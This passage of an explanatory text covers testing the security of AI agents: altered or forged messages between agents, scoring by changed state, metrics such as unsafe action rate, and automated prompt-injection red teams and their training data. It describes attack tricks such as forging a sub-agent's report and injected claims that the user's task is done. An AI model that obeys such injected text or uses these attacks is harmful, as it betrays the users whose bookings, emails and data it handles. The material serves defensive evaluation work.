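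To test communication between agents, the tester records a normal exchange and replays it with one message altered, leaving the models and tools unchanged. For example, the tester could delete the word "unconfirmed" from a sub-agent's report or forge a report in the sub-agent's name.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, built software that does this during a run. It intercepts a message after one agent writes it and before the next reads it, and can drop, delay, repeat or corrupt it. Messages in normal runs pass through the same software unchanged, so the software itself can't explain a difference in results. The researchers also check whether each fault reached its target, which avoids the problem that Shaw found.

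Across more than 29,000 runs, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, as in the lost-label example. These were simulated accidents, and an attacker who chose what to remove could probably do more harm.

Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite a fault, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies. The advantage came mainly from cases where a later agent could get the missing evidence another way. Test results for one arrangement of agents may therefore be a poor guide to another, even with the same models and tasks.

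### Running the whole system and scoring the result

Separate tests can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted calls, so the tester also has to run the whole product with the models, permissions and filters that customers get. A stronger sub-agent should not be substituted, because it may reject forgeries that the weaker one would accept. The runs should include ordinary tasks to show whether the safeguards stop the agent from doing its job.

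The score should depend on what changed: which bookings exist, which emails left the system, and what the agent saved to memory. *INFUSE* checks the environment before shutting it down and doesn't count an attack as successful just because the agent noticed or quoted the hostile text.

Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent calls the attacker's target tool can greatly overstate the success rate. When Shaw scored 258 attack runs this way, the success rate was 21.7%, but it fell to 1.2% when he counted only calls whose arguments served the attacker's goal. In most of the supposed successes, the agent was using the same tool for the user's legitimate task. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so it isn't clear how common the error is.

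Checking only the final state can also miss failures. If the assistant leaks a private detail in a web request, every booking and file will look normal afterwards. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for examining the agent's whole sequence of reasoning and actions. The best record would include the final state and every attempted call, even blocked ones, and be kept where the agent can't edit it.

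### Metrics for agent security

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several metrics that a tester can calculate from such records. The simplest is the unsafe action rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that breaks policy:

UAR = (scenarios with a violation) / (all scenarios)

They also define a policy adherence rate, the share of individual actions that comply with policy. The two rates can give very different impressions. Suppose the travel assistant takes 2,000 actions across 100 scenarios and makes one forbidden payment in each of five scenarios. Its unsafe action rate is 5%, but its policy adherence rate is 99.75%. The unsafe action rate is usually more informative, because hundreds of harmless searches don't make up for a forbidden payment.

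Other metrics cover different aspects of an attack:

- **Time to contain** is the time between the start of an incident and the moment when software or an operator stops it. A tester can measure it in drills, for example by starting a harmless endless loop. The slowest cases matter as well as the median, because one long incident can do most of the damage.
- **Out-of-role action rate** is the share of actions that an agent's role doesn't allow. It would reveal a currency agent that reads hotel bookings, but not a booking agent that cancels the wrong hotel.
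- **Privilege-escalation distance** is the smallest number of steps between untrusted input and a powerful action. It helps to locate short, unguarded routes, but by default it counts a weak check and a strong one equally.
- **Cost-exploit susceptibility** is the expected bill under a particular attack over a fixed period. It would catch the slow tool server described earlier.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn against letting the system under test grade itself. They recommend fixed checks on calls, files and network traffic where possible, and human review of a sample of the automated labels.

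### Red teams that repeat the same attack

Many developers use automated red teams, which are models that write attacks and learn from the results. They then train the agent to resist the attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a red team that succeeds more often doesn't always produce better training data.

They had two published red-team programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They trained a copy of the model on each collection of successful attacks, then tested each copy with three attack methods it hadn't seen. The table also includes their own program, PIPETTE-Red. The last two rows show the highest success rate among the three methods on 40 test tasks.

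| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 33% | 69% | 71% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after training by trial and reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Hijacked after training on examples of correct actions | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

When trained with reinforcement learning, the model that saw PISmith's larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack than the one that saw RL-Hammer's. The same was true for another model, Llama 3.1 8B, with both kinds of training.

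The explanation He and colleagues favour is that the programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

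PIPETTE-Red instead rewards new strategies. A language model rates how well the strategies found so far explain a new attack, giving a score E between 0 and 1. The extra reward is:

reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, so the program can't earn the reward with a new attack that fails. PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest of the three and led to the lowest hijack rates, which suggests that a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

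The evidence that extra attacks can make a model less safe is fairly weak. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The other differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith were one or two tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which RL-Hammer's attacks were added to an existing training set. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and the added attacks were concentrated on two templates.

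There is better evidence that red teams repeat themselves. In one training run described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), 79% of successful attacks belonged to one family. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, explain why this matters for testing as well as training. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best attack of type c. If a test covers only some types, then:

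lowest R(c) among tested types ≥ lowest R(c) among all types

A test overstates an agent's robustness unless it includes the type of attack that works best against that agent. It can also overstate robustness if it leaves out reasoning, actions or messages between agents, because an attacker can target whichever layer wasn't tested.

Damianakis and Psounis suggest reporting technique coverage, the share of known techniques that produced at least one successful attack. Their program, AutoPI, tries every entry in a catalogue of 34 techniques and their variants. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded with over 90% of the techniques, while no other program they tested exceeded 65%. AutoPI has an advantage because it searches the same catalogue that defines the score. The catalogue also covers only ways to write an injection, so even full coverage would leave tool code and permissions untested.

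### Cost, updates and standards

Each attempt in a test of the whole agent requires a complete run, so trying 34 techniques at five entry points, with ten attempts per combination, would take 1,700 runs for a single task. Scripted tests of the action layer need no model, so a developer can repeat them after every code change. Full runs make more sense before a release, or when the agent gets a new model, tool or permission.

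A small test can't show that attacks rarely succeed. If all 43 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 7%, at 95% confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest blocking an update if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points, and give 100 trials per type of attack as an example. But reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 scenarios for each version. With 100 trials, the rule would often block harmless updates and miss harmful ones.

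Results also become outdated when a supplier changes the model, which can happen without the tester noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but received Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had served each call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the model and harness versions, the agent's permissions and the computing budget with every security claim.

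No standard benchmark covers the whole procedure. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of a common platform even for prompt injection. Of the 11 security benchmarks compared in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, ten test only single agents. A fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, so it would probably be more useful to standardise the list of entry points, the scoring rules and the reporting requirements, and to keep changing the attacks.
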